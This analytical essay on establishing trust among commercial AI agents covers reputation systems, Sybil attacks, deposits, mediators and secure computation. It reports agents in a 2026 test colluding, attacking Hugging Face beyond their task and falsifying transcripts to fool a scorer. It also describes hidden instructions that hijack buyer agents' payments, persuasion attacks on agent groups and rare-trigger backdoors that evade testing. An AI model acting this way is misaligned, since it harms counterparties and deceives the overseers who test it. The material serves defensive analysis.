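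Checking evidence removes the need to ask an authority about every interaction, but the supplier must still choose which authorities to trust, and some of them can fail without anyone noticing. An attestation signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, so repeating the check gives the same wrong result.

Having several anchors does not automatically help. A supplier that accepts an attestation from any of several hardware makers gives forgers more keys to steal, as happens with web certificates. If it requires matching attestations from two particular makers, a forger needs both keys. If each maker independently has a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, the chance that both do is 0.01%. But the manufacturer would then have to run its agent on both kinds of machine and get the same order from each, which is difficult when a language model may word its answer differently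 every time.

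## Judging how an unknown agent will behave

An agent's credentials show who will answer for its conduct, but they are little help in predicting that conduct. An agent can pass every check on its identity, permission and software and still ship the wrong part because, for example, its principal set it up to deceive, it misread the order, or someone else manipulated it with a hostile message.

### Hundreds of intruders from one known operator

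The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that knowing who operates an agent guarantees little about how it will behave. OpenAI ran all the agents involved. It was testing their hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 700 or so attackers came from this group. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them.

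A credential naming OpenAI as the principal would have been accurate for all of these agents. Their behaviour was also strongly correlated, so a company that uses five agents from one operator to check a deal may get the same mistake five times.

The incident doesn't show how often commercial agents misbehave. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

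### Agents as customers

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), to see how agents treat one another in ordinary business. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or building contractor that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. It could search, exchange messages with businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

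Some businesses advertised with invented awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors, and some hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. When that agent ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, the hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the business that had planted them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks.

With every model, agents favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers using GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, ended up 44% worse off. A dishonest supplier might therefore win business by replying fastest, without forging anything.

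All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The manipulation results are probably the most outdated, since the best model already resisted nearly every attempt. The preference for first offers is harder to dismiss because strong and weak models shared it. A company can guard against it cheaply by having ordinary software collect offers until a deadline and pass them to the agent in random order.

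### Liars and persuaders

Agents may also be better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *WOLF* (2025) is a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion. It separately measures how often agents deceive, how well they detect deception, and how suspicion changes from round to round. Its guiding hypothesis is that deception improves faster than detection as models advance. The benchmark can measure skill, but because the rules require some players to lie, it can't measure how often a supplier's agent would choose to lie.

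Related research puts one hostile agent into a group that is trying to answer questions correctly. The agents answer, read one another's arguments and revise their answers over several rounds. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), the adversary generated several arguments for a wrong answer to find more persuasive ones. The researchers measured its influence by how far the group's accuracy fell and how much more often the others agreed with it.

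A persuasive insider can still mislead a group of agents. In *Persuasion from Within* (November 2026), such an insider cut a group's accuracy from 69% to 25%, whereas an earlier attack method cut it to about 43%. Three filters that screened the messages agents received raised accuracy only to between 32% and 46%, because the insider's messages were well formed and convincing. Training the agents against such attacks kept accuracy at 69% with the insider present.

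The attack's success also depended on which agents could talk to each other. It failed when the insider could reach only one other agent and that agent was hard to sway. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites research in which a single correct dissenter made agents much less likely to give in. If the manufacturer has a panel of agents review a purchase, it should not let the supplier's agent argue with all of them. One agent could handle the conversation and pass only documents to the rest.

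### How reputation works, and how to fake it

A buyer that can't predict an agent's conduct can look at its record. A reputation system usually works like this:

1. After a deal, the buyer's agent rates the seller's agent, for example from 0 to 100.
2. A registry stores the rating under the seller's identifier.
3. Software combines all the ratings into a score, often an average.
4. The next buyer reads the score and decides whether to deal and how much to risk.

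The score deters cheating because a bad one costs the seller future business. If that business is worth *F* to the seller, cheating brings a gain *g*, and buyers discover and report it with probability *p*, a seller that cares only about average profit stays honest as long as

*pF* > *g*

*F* shrinks to almost nothing if the seller plans to leave the market or can return under a new name.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a market in which GPT-4o agents played buyers and sellers, and questioned the sellers about their plans. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. In 63% of cases sellers also intended to return under a new identity, and in 23% they intended to build a reputation on cheap goods and then cheat on expensive ones. The questions may have suggested some of these plans,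 but people behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite a study in which eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site.

These sellers had to earn their ratings, but someone who can create identities freely can fake them with a Sybil attack. Suppose one person registers 100 agents and has each of them rate the other 99 at 100 points. Every agent then has 99 perfect reviews. If each rating costs a quarter of a cent, the 9,900 ratings cost about $25, plus registration. When one agent loses its reputation by cheating a customer, the person can switch to any of the other 99.

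Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that a count of agents can mislead. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz, which found the site's database open to outsiders, reported that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each. A vote among these agents would not have represented 1.5 million independent parties, although owning many agents is not misconduct in itself.

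If identities are bound to principals, a registry can ignore all ratings between agents with the same principal, including the 9,900 reviews. A buyer can also start from companies it already knows and count only ratings that lead back to them through a chain of genuine deals. It would then ignore the 100 agents' ratings until somebody in its circle vouched for one of them. The disadvantage is that the buyer can't distinguish these agents from an honest newcomer, since nobody in its circle has vouched for the newcomer either.

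Even an honest record describes the past, and an agent keeps its score when its operator replaces the model.

### ERC-8004 in practice

The largest experiment with open reputation for agents runs on public blockchains, shared databases that no single party controls. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores ratings from clients. The third, for independent checks of an agent's work, had no confirmed live deployment by mid-May.

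Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating up to 13 May on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
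| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. Shared funding strongly suggests that the accounts are linked but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same exchange. Two other findings support the suspicion. Groups of flagged reviewers worked through long lists of agents, giving near-identical scores, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent.

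The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and rate from there. The scores are also easy to move. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

changes the average to any target τ. The registry accepts numbers with up to 38 digits, so there is practically always room for such a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. If the registry capped ratings at 100, an attacker who wanted to raise an average would need

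*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. Lifting an agent with 20 ratings from an average of 60 to 90 takes 60 fake ratings, or about 16 cents on Base. For the median agent, one was enough to reach 90.

The averages are often meaningless because the same field holds percentages, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even among entries labelled "review", some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

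The standard itself warns against unfiltered averages and relies on other services to build better scores from the raw data. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, tying each rating to a real payment and limiting the influence of each principal. The limit on each principal matters most, because an attacker can overturn a median by submitting more fake ratings than there are genuine ones. Outvoting 1,000 genuine ratings on Base would cost under $3. A payment requirement adds little if the attacker owns both the paying and receiving accounts, because the money comes back to them.

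So far, there is little money to steal. The median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) likewise describes early use of ERC-8004 as having many registrations but little activity. It argues that blockchains can make specific claims auditable, such as whether a payment took place, without making trust unnecessary. The measurements so far support that limited claim much better than the idea that buyers can use an open registry to decide whom to trust.

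### Money at risk

A deposit does not depend on the seller's future plans. Before the deal, the seller places a sum *D* with a third party or locks it in a program on a blockchain. If nobody proves misconduct within a set period, the seller gets it back. Otherwise it forfeits the deposit, often to the buyer. If cheating brings a gain *g* and the chance of being caught and penalised is *p*, the deposit deters a risk-neutral principal, one that cares only about average profit, only if

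*pD* > *g*

Suppose a supplier can save €10,000 on a €50,000 order by shipping an unapproved part. If the manufacturer would discover and prove this 40% of the time, the deposit must exceed €25,000. At 5%, it must exceed €200,000, four times the value of the order. A small improvement in inspection can therefore greatly reduce the deposit required. The deposit must also grow with the number of open deals. If one deposit covers 20 such orders and the supplier can cheat on all of them before anyone notices, the gain is €200,000, and the deposit must exceed €500,000 even with a 40% chance of discovery and proof.

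Lei and colleagues tested deposits in their simulated market. Sellers earned $4 on a good item they described honestly and $6 on a poor item they passed off as good. In half of the experiment, sellers could offer a guarantee backed by an $8 deposit, and a buyer could challenge a sale for $1. A successful challenge turned a cheating seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Because cheating earned only $2 more than honesty, a chance of penalty above 25% made it less profitable than honesty on average.

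Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled. Sellers' profits also rose, because buyers bought more. The evidence is thin, with only five runs per condition and a model from 2024. In a further test, where sellers could message one another and faced a simulated price war, deposits made little difference, with 8.0 deceptive sales compared with 9.8 without them. Both figures are far below 45.8, so something else in that set-up seems to have reduced cheating more than the deposits did.

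Deposits also influence principals rather than agents. A supplier with €25,000 at stake has a good reason to supervise its agent, but the deposit will not stop a hijacked agent, whereas a circuit breaker might. OpenAI had nothing to gain from the attack on Hugging Face, and a deposit would hardly have changed its agents' behaviour, but it would at least have given Hugging Face some quick compensation.

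### Who decides that an agent cheated

In the simulation, the software had access to the true quality of every item, so every challenge was decided correctly. In real trade, somebody has to judge each challenge. A program can check whether a payment arrived on time, but establishing whether a component meets a safety standard may require a laboratory.

Wrong decisions weaken the deterrent. If an honest seller loses its deposit with probability *f*, honesty no longer protects it fully, and the condition becomes

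(*p* − *f*)*D* > *g*

When the judge cannot tell honest sellers from cheats, *p* equals *f* and no deposit is large enough.

Huang and colleagues propose replacing the single judge with a panel of software checkers, AI models and human experts. Panel members put up stakes, which they can lose for bad judgements, and members with larger stakes have more influence. The researchers prove, under their assumptions, that the method reaches correct results when up to 30% of participants are hostile. In tests on AI reasoning, it was right 72.4% of the time.

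An accuracy of 72.4% would be too low for deciding who loses a deposit. If a panel judged every order and was equally accurate for honest and dishonest sellers, it would take the deposit from 72.4% of dishonest sellers (*p*) and 27.6% of honest ones (*f*), so *p* − *f* would be 0.448. To deter a gain of €10,000, the deposit would have to exceed about €22,300. An honest seller could then expect to lose about €6,200 per order, and few would stay in the market. In practice, buyers would dispute only some orders, which would reduce honest sellers' losses, but a buyer that receives the forfeited money has a reason to complain about a good part. Charging buyers a fee for failed challenges would discourage this.

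Whoever judges also gains power over everyone with money on deposit. A buyer and a seller that distrust each other must both trust the judge, or at least trust that nobody controls too much of the judging panel.

### Testing agents against one another

Tests can reveal bad conduct before it costs a customer money. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is building a shared place for such tests, the Scaling Trust Arena. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, it will be a physical site where agents run organisations in a small economy, trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. The Arena should open in early 2027, as part of a programme worth nearly £50 million.

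ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) set out the rules as planned in February. Each agent receives a task and a security policy, such as a ban on leaking certain data, and its score depends on both. An agent that avoided leaks by refusing every deal would therefore still fail its task. Red teams aim only to make other agents break their policies. The plan includes an initial prize pool of £8 million and a quarterly snapshot of the rankings.

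Paying attackers is a sensible way to find weaknesses that developers would rather not look for, including those that appear only when agents interact.

But an agent that passes may still have hidden capabilities. It might misbehave only when it sees a rare signal, such as one particular eight-digit part number in an order. A million random test orders, all with different part numbers, would have only a 1% chance of including it. The developer may have planted the signal, or it may have arisen by accident in training, and the agent's ordinary behaviour would look the same either way.

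An agent may also try to cheat on the test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident studied how their test scored them and tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications it saw were small trials, mostly meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read the transcripts. METR could not rule out that it had missed more careful falsifications, which would have been harder to find. Whoever runs a test should therefore keep the records where the agents cannot reach them.

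A buyer can make a test harder to recognise by using real orders. The manufacturer could buy a few cheap parts from an unknown supplier, inspect them and raise its limit gradually. Because the test is a real sale, the supplier's agent cannot tell it from any other small order. But the agent can easily tell a €20 order from a €50,000 one, so good conduct on small orders is weak evidence of how it will behave on orders large enough to be worth cheating on.

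## Replacing a trusted mediator with a protocol

Two agents that cannot predict each other's behaviour may still do well with help from a third party. Game theorists call the third party a mediator if the players trust it to keep their secrets and follow an announced rule. Unlike a platform that controls access to a market, a mediator is usually something players are free to ignore. Theorists have also worked out when players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves.

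### A mediator that only gives advice

Suppose two manufacturers' agents, A and B, want the same scarce stock. Each can ask for half or demand it all, and if both demand it all, the supplier cancels both orders. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, analyses a game of this kind, known as chicken, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B asks for half | B demands all |
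|---|---|---|
| A asks for half | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A demands all | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has one in which A always demands everything, another in which B does, and a symmetric one. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent asks for half with probability two-thirds and otherwise demands everything, so both orders fail one time in nine and each agent averages 4⅔.

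A mediator can improve on this. It picks one of the three outcomes other than (0, 0), each with probability 1/3, and tells each agent only its own part. Both agents know the rule, and A does best to obey if B does:

- If A hears "demand all", B must have heard "ask for half". Obeying pays 7 and disobeying pays 6.
- If A hears "ask for half", B is equally likely to have heard either. Obeying pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

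The same holds for B, so the advice forms a correlated equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by departing from its recommendation while the other follows its own. Each agent's average payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

This works only because the mediator doesn't tell either agent what it told the other. If A found out that B had also heard "ask for half", A would demand everything and get 7 instead of 6. A public coin toss to decide who may demand everything needs no secrecy, but it gives each agent only 4.5 on average.

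People respond to such advice roughly as the theory predicts. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had volunteers play chicken with slightly different payoffs. The volunteers typically followed recommendations only if these formed a correlated equilibrium that paid better than the Nash equilibria. They were less willing to follow a plan that would have paid both players even more but let a player advised to yield gain by disobeying.

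### A mediator that acts for its clients

Advice is useless when each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. Suppose two companies have agreed to exchange datasets, and each can send good data or junk. If both send good data, each gets 4, and if both send junk, each gets 1. If only one sends junk, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company always gets more by sending junk, so both do.

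Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a stronger mediator, which acts on behalf of any player that authorises it. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, describe its offer as a conditional contract. Here the contract would state that if both companies sign, the mediator sends good data for both, and if only one signs, it sends junk for that one. The game then has a third option:

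| | B sends good data | B sends junk | B signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends good data | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| A sends junk | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A signs | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A gets at least as much by signing as by either alternative. If both sign, each gets 4. The mediator needs no power to punish anyone, but it must control what its clients send.

Game theorists call the result a mediated equilibrium. In symmetric games, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediator can always make the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. Groups that deviate together are harder to deter than individuals. Tennenholtz reports in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that in a symmetric game with *n* players, a mediator can also deter groups of up to *k* if *k*! divides *n*. This guarantee covers groups of three among six players (3! = 6), but not among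 seven. The strongest guarantees generally require a mediator that sees everyone's actions, for example because all messages pass through its router. Such a mediator could monitor everyone and might become a bottleneck.

AI can learn the mediator's role, but training it only to maximise the total payoff is not enough. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside agents in simple games. When they rewarded it only for the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to use it because its plan did not suit them or because they could exploit the agents that had signed. The researchers fixed this by also requiring the mediator to make signing worthwhile for each agent.

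### When the agents can do the work themselves

Messages alone cannot replace the second kind of mediator. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma can promise each other good data, but each still gains by breaking the promise. They need something that binds them, such as an escrow service or a program on a blockchain that holds both datasets.

A mediator that only collects information and gives advice is easier to replace. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) brings together the conditions under which players can reproduce its results by sending each other ordinary messages. Many of these conditions come from a 2006 paper by Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern. There are *n* players, and the solution must withstand up to *k* who collude for profit and up to *t* others who behave arbitrarily, perhaps because they are faulty or malicious.

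These results assume that messages arrive on a known schedule. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) extends them to networks where a message can take any length of time. The last column of the table shows the smallest group that can tolerate two colluders and one arbitrary player (*k* = 2, *t* = 1).

| Timing | Players needed | Extra assumptions | Result | Smallest group |
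|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | None | Exact | 10 |
| Scheduled | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | Punishment, known payoffs | Exact | 8 |
| Scheduled | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | Broadcast to all players at once | Small error | 7 |
| Scheduled | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | Cryptography | Small error | 6 |
| Scheduled | *n* > *k* + *t* | Cryptography and a registry of keys | Small error | 4 |
| Any delay | *n* > 4*k* + 4*t* | None | Exact | 13 |
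| Any delay | *n* > 3*k* + 4*t* | Punishment, known payoffs | Exact | 11 |
| Any delay | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | None | Small error | 10 |
| Any delay | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | Punishment, known payoffs | Small error | 8 |

A "punishment" is a response available to the honest players, such as cancelling the whole deal, that leaves everyone worse off than the planned outcome. The honest players need to know the colluders' payoffs to be sure of this. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, punishment also has to work when an agent waits forever for one. The agent must therefore leave instructions for someone else to carry out, or the default outcome must itself be a punishment. Cryptography helps only against players with limited computing power.

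A short argument shows where the factors 3 and 4 come from. Let *b* = *k* + *t* be the number of possible cheats. Each player hides its secret in a random polynomial of degree *b* and gives every player one point on the curve. Any *b* points reveal nothing about the secret, while *b* + 1 determine it. To recover a secret, the players pool their points, of which up to *b* may be false. The true curve fits at least *n* − *b* of them. If a wrong curve fitted as many, the two curves would share at least *n* − 2*b* points, but different curves of degree *b* share at most *b*. The players can therefore identify the true curve if

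*n* − 2*b* > *b*, or *n* > 3*b*

With unlimited delays, a player cannot tell a silent cheat from a slow honest player, so it can wait for only *n* − *b* points. Replacing *n* with *n* − *b* in the condition *n* > 3*b* gives *n* > 4*b*.

A group of ten agents with up to three cheats can replace the mediator exactly if messages arrive on schedule, because ten is more than three times the number of cheats. If messages don't arrive on schedule, the group needs three more agents or has to accept a small chance of error. It can also impose a schedule by treating every late agent as faulty, but if the deadline is tight, honest agents with slow connections will count towards the three faults it can tolerate.

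An ordinary purchase involves only two agents, either of which may cheat (*n* = 2, *k* = 1, *t* = 0). The first three conditions fail but the fourth holds (2 > 1), so two agents can replace a mediator only by using cryptography and accepting a small error. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern also prove that, in general, the time this takes must grow as the permitted error shrinks or depend on the agents' payoffs.

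The limits are worst cases, and in some games smaller groups can manage without a mediator. But the positive results don't guarantee a good outcome. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) points out that replacing a mediator with a protocol preserves the equilibrium the mediator supported but may add new ones, so the agents could settle on an outcome the mediator would never have recommended.

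### Comparing two price limits in secret

These protocols build on secure multi-party computation, a set of methods by which parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn nothing beyond that result. Take the buyer that will pay up to €50,000 and the seller that wants at least €44,000. They want to know whether a deal is possible before they bargain, but neither wants to reveal its limit. With a method called garbled circuits, they can proceed as follows:

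1. They write the test "is the buyer's limit at least the seller's?" as a circuit of simple logic gates. Each limit enters as 16 binary digits, enough for amounts up to €65,535.
2. The buyer's software gives every wire in the circuit two random labels, one meaning 0 and the other 1. It then encrypts each gate's table. For an AND gate with input labels *a*₀, *a*₁ and *b*₀, *b*₁, the labels *a*₁ and *b*₁ together unlock the output label for 1, and each of the other three pairs unlocks the label for 0.
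3. The buyer sends the encrypted tables and the labels for its own 16 digits. The labels look random, so the seller learns nothing from them.
4. The seller obtains the labels for its own digits by "oblivious transfer", which lets it pick one label from each pair without the buyer learning which one.
5. The seller works through the gates and ends up with one final label. The buyer tells it which final label means "yes", and the seller reports the result.

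With standard techniques, such a comparison takes only 16 AND gates at about 32 bytes each, so the encrypted tables fit into about half a kilobyte. The oblivious transfers add more data, but the slowest part is probably waiting for a few messages to cross the network.

The method hides the inputs, but the result can still reveal them. If the seller may repeat the test with different limits, it can halve the range each time and find the buyer's exact limit in 16 runs. Asking for a fair price is riskier still, because if the circuit returned the midpoint, €47,000, the seller could compute 2 × 47,000 − 44,000 and get the buyer's €50,000 from a single run. Either side can also enter a false limit, because the protocol cannot verify the true one.

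The simple version above also relies on both agents to follow the steps. A dishonest buyer could encrypt a different circuit, for example one that exposes the seller's limit, and a dishonest seller could read the answer and then quit without sharing it. Stronger versions detect a wrong circuit but require more computation and communication. Stopping one side from leaving early with the answer is harder when there are only two parties.

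The time and data transfer that cryptographic protocols need rise steeply with the size of the computation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, collect figures for running language models under cryptographic protection. One system needs about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 100-token answer would take over eight hours. Another had to transfer about 285 gigabytes. ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* describes advanced cryptographic protocols and trusted hardware as becoming practical. For cryptography, that description is much more accurate for comparing prices than for running a language model.

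### An AI model as the trusted third party

Many questions between companies can't be expressed as a circuit of reasonable size. The manufacturer might ask whether a supplier's confidential design meets its own confidential specification, when both are long documents in ordinary language. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an isolated AI model read both documents and answer. The parties would first agree on the model, the prompt, which inputs the model accepts and which outputs it may give. The model must also retain nothing after each run.

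If only "yes" or "no" can leave the isolated environment, the answer reveals at most one bit per run, even if hostile text in a document hijacks the model. The response time could reveal more unless every run takes equally long. Limiting the output doesn't ensure that the answer is right, and a supplier could hide an instruction to answer "yes" in its design. Shumailov and colleagues' own examples include research groups checking whether they are working on the same idea, and a regulator checking a company's code for insecure storage of user data.

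Cryptography remains better for precise tasks. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether proposed colourings of small graphs gave any two connected points the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It wrote a correct program for the check more often, which suggests that a model could turn a vague question into code and a cryptographic protocol could then run that code on the private data.

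Duddu and He built the first working system of this kind, using secure hardware and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Because the models answer in free text, a short list of permitted outputs cannot limit what leaks, so Duddu and He trained the models to resist attempts to extract secrets and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. Without these defences, hostile questions about a private document extracted sensitive details nearly every time from two of the three models and more than half the time from the third. With them, the rate fell to between 1% and 3%. An answer took about 11 seconds, or 40 if it needed rewriting.

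That is hundreds of times faster than cryptography, but the models still leaked some secrets. When questions asked for secrets indirectly, the leak rate was as high as 5%. At that rate, an agent that could ask 20 such questions would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of extracting something, if the attempts were independent. The models also made many mistakes. When they had to identify which categories of record the parties' private sets had in common, they scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Larger models would probably do better.

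Parties using garbled circuits rely on mathematics and on software that experts can examine, whereas parties using an AI model must trust the hardware's maker, the model's host, and the model's judgement. They must also trust that nobody has planted hidden behaviour in the model. An open model is easier to inspect, but a dishonest party can practise on its own copy until it finds text that produces the answer it wants. There is also no established rule for who should host the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral party, so the companies would still need to find a third party they both trust.

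### Who counts as a player

Both the thresholds and the limit on repeated questions assume that the agents know how many independent parties they are dealing with. On an open network, one party can pose as many. Suppose *h* honest agents form a group and an attacker joins under *m* false identities. The exact protocol for scheduled messages needs *h* + *m* > 3*m*, so the attacker breaks the guarantee with

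*m* ≥ *h*/2

Ten honest agents can tolerate four false identities but not five. With unlimited delays, the bound falls to *h*/3, where *h* is the number of honest agents, so four false identities are enough to defeat the same ten. The average owner on Moltbook had 88 agents, enough to defeat the scheduled version in a group with up to 176 honest members. Similarly, a seller that may test a buyer's price limit only once can return under 15 new names and complete its 16 runs.

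Linking every agent to a principal prevents this kind of attack but does not make the agents independent. If ten companies' agents run on the same model, one hostile message might mislead all ten. The group should then set *t* to ten, which means that even the exact protocol for scheduled messages needs at least 31 players. A group can keep *t* low by requiring its members to use different models, but somebody has to check that they do.

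The protocols are also slow for large groups. A mediator exchanges two messages with each agent, or 20 for a group of ten. If every agent writes to every other, each round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 90 for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred. The number of rounds also grows, roughly in proportion to the size of the group and the depth of the circuit (the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence). These protocols therefore suit small groups of known companies much better than an open market.

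Even small groups need to know who sent each message. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that where their protocols use a registry of keys, the players shift their trust from the mediator to the registry. This can be a good exchange, because the registry sees neither the price limits nor the result, and it is needed mainly when a member joins, so it need not slow down any deal. But it decides whom the others count as separate players. A dishonest registry that added five accomplices to a group of ten honest agents could break the exact protocol without seeing a transaction.

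## Who controls the mediator

A mediator's power does not depend on how much it slows others down. A registry of keys, for example, can hold great power without causing any delay.

### Two costs that move separately

The cost of a bottleneck consists of waiting and of transactions that fail because of overload or an outage. Suppose participants attempt *N* transactions a year through a mediator. Each one waits *t* seconds on average, at a cost of *c* per second, and a share *q* of them fails, with a loss of *v* each. The yearly cost is

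*B* = *N*(*tc* + *qv*)

*B* is €21,500 for a million transactions if each is delayed by 0.15 seconds, at a cost of one cent a second, and 0.1% of them fail, losing €20 of profit each. Delay accounts for only €1,500 of that.

Concentrated control is the power to exclude participants, charge them, watch them and set their rules. Its main limit is the participant's next best option. If a participant gains *U* a year through the mediator, could gain *W* through the best alternative, and would pay *S* to switch, exclusion costs it, in the first year,

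*P* = *U* − *W* + *S*

The mediator can also raise its fees or impose unwelcome rules, and a participant would do better to leave only once its losses from these exceed *P*. The value of the mediator's power to watch participants is harder to estimate, because they may never find out what it has learned about them.

Suppose each supplier that a manufacturer can reach is worth €500 a year to it. A large marketplace has 900 suppliers, a small one has 100, and switching costs €50,000, so *P* is €450,000. The large marketplace then buys more servers, which relieves the bottleneck and reduces *B* almost to zero. Its greater speed also draws 50 suppliers away from the small marketplace, which raises *P* to €500,000 and gives the large marketplace more power over the manufacturer.

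An understaffed public office can hold up business for weeks even though it has very little control, because it must register every applicant who meets published conditions and charge a fee fixed by law.

### How a mediator becomes hard to leave

Network effects widen the gap between *U* and *W*, because suppliers join the marketplace with the most buyers and buyers follow the suppliers. Switching costs raise *S*, for example when an agent would have to leave its ratings behind or a company would have to rebuild its software. Data that only the mediator sees also raises *U*. A marketplace with records of a million deals can detect fraud better than a newcomer can, and its operator can use the same records to work out which products it could profitably sell itself.

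Control is not inevitable. If suppliers can cheaply list on both marketplaces, *W* rises to match *U* and only the switching cost remains. Whether participants can use several mediators at once matters more than how large any one mediator is.

*Agentic AI, trust and architecture* (Gabaliņa, Seturidze et al., 2026), a paper from a European Commission project, warns that early choices about identity, delegation and discovery for agents are quickly becoming irreversible. It compares whoever governs an agent's access to services with the internet providers and large platforms of earlier decades. The warning is a forecast, and agents are so new that few companies have yet had reason to switch. But several companies are already competing to govern that access.

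### Cloudflare's list of recognised agents

Cloudflare's network stands between many websites and their visitors, so it can check agents before they reach a site. In August 2025 it introduced a category called "signed agents", which Lee, in *The age of agents*, describes. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator of an agent, or of the remote browser the agent uses, applies to join Cloudflare's directory.
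2. Cloudflare reviews the application and accepts or rejects it.
3. The agent's software signs each request to a website, using an open protocol called Web Bot Auth.
4. Cloudflare checks the signature and applies the website owner's rules for that kind of visitor.

The first agents on Cloudflare's list were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own remote browser is in the same category, so the company judges products that compete with its own.

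In July 2026 Cloudflare merged signed agents into its list of verified bots. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an agent must identify itself honestly and must not abuse its access, for example by sending too many requests. Cloudflare removes agents that break these rules from a global allowlist. It has since added a harsher penalty. Cloudflare may withdraw verified status from all of an organisation's agents if the organisation repeatedly breaks the policy, or follows it with one agent while violating it with another. This closes a loophole, but it lets one company's decision affect an operator's whole business. Rejected applicants can see the reason, though the policy mentions no appeal to an outside body.

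Cloudflare's other products closely match the remaining parts of concentrated control. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes tools that let site owners see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. Lohe's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (2026) opened a waiting list for a service that can charge for any web page, dataset or tool behind Cloudflare. Cloudflare also chooses the default settings. From 15 September 2026, domains that newly join its network block agents by default on pages with advertising, according to Cloudflare (2026).

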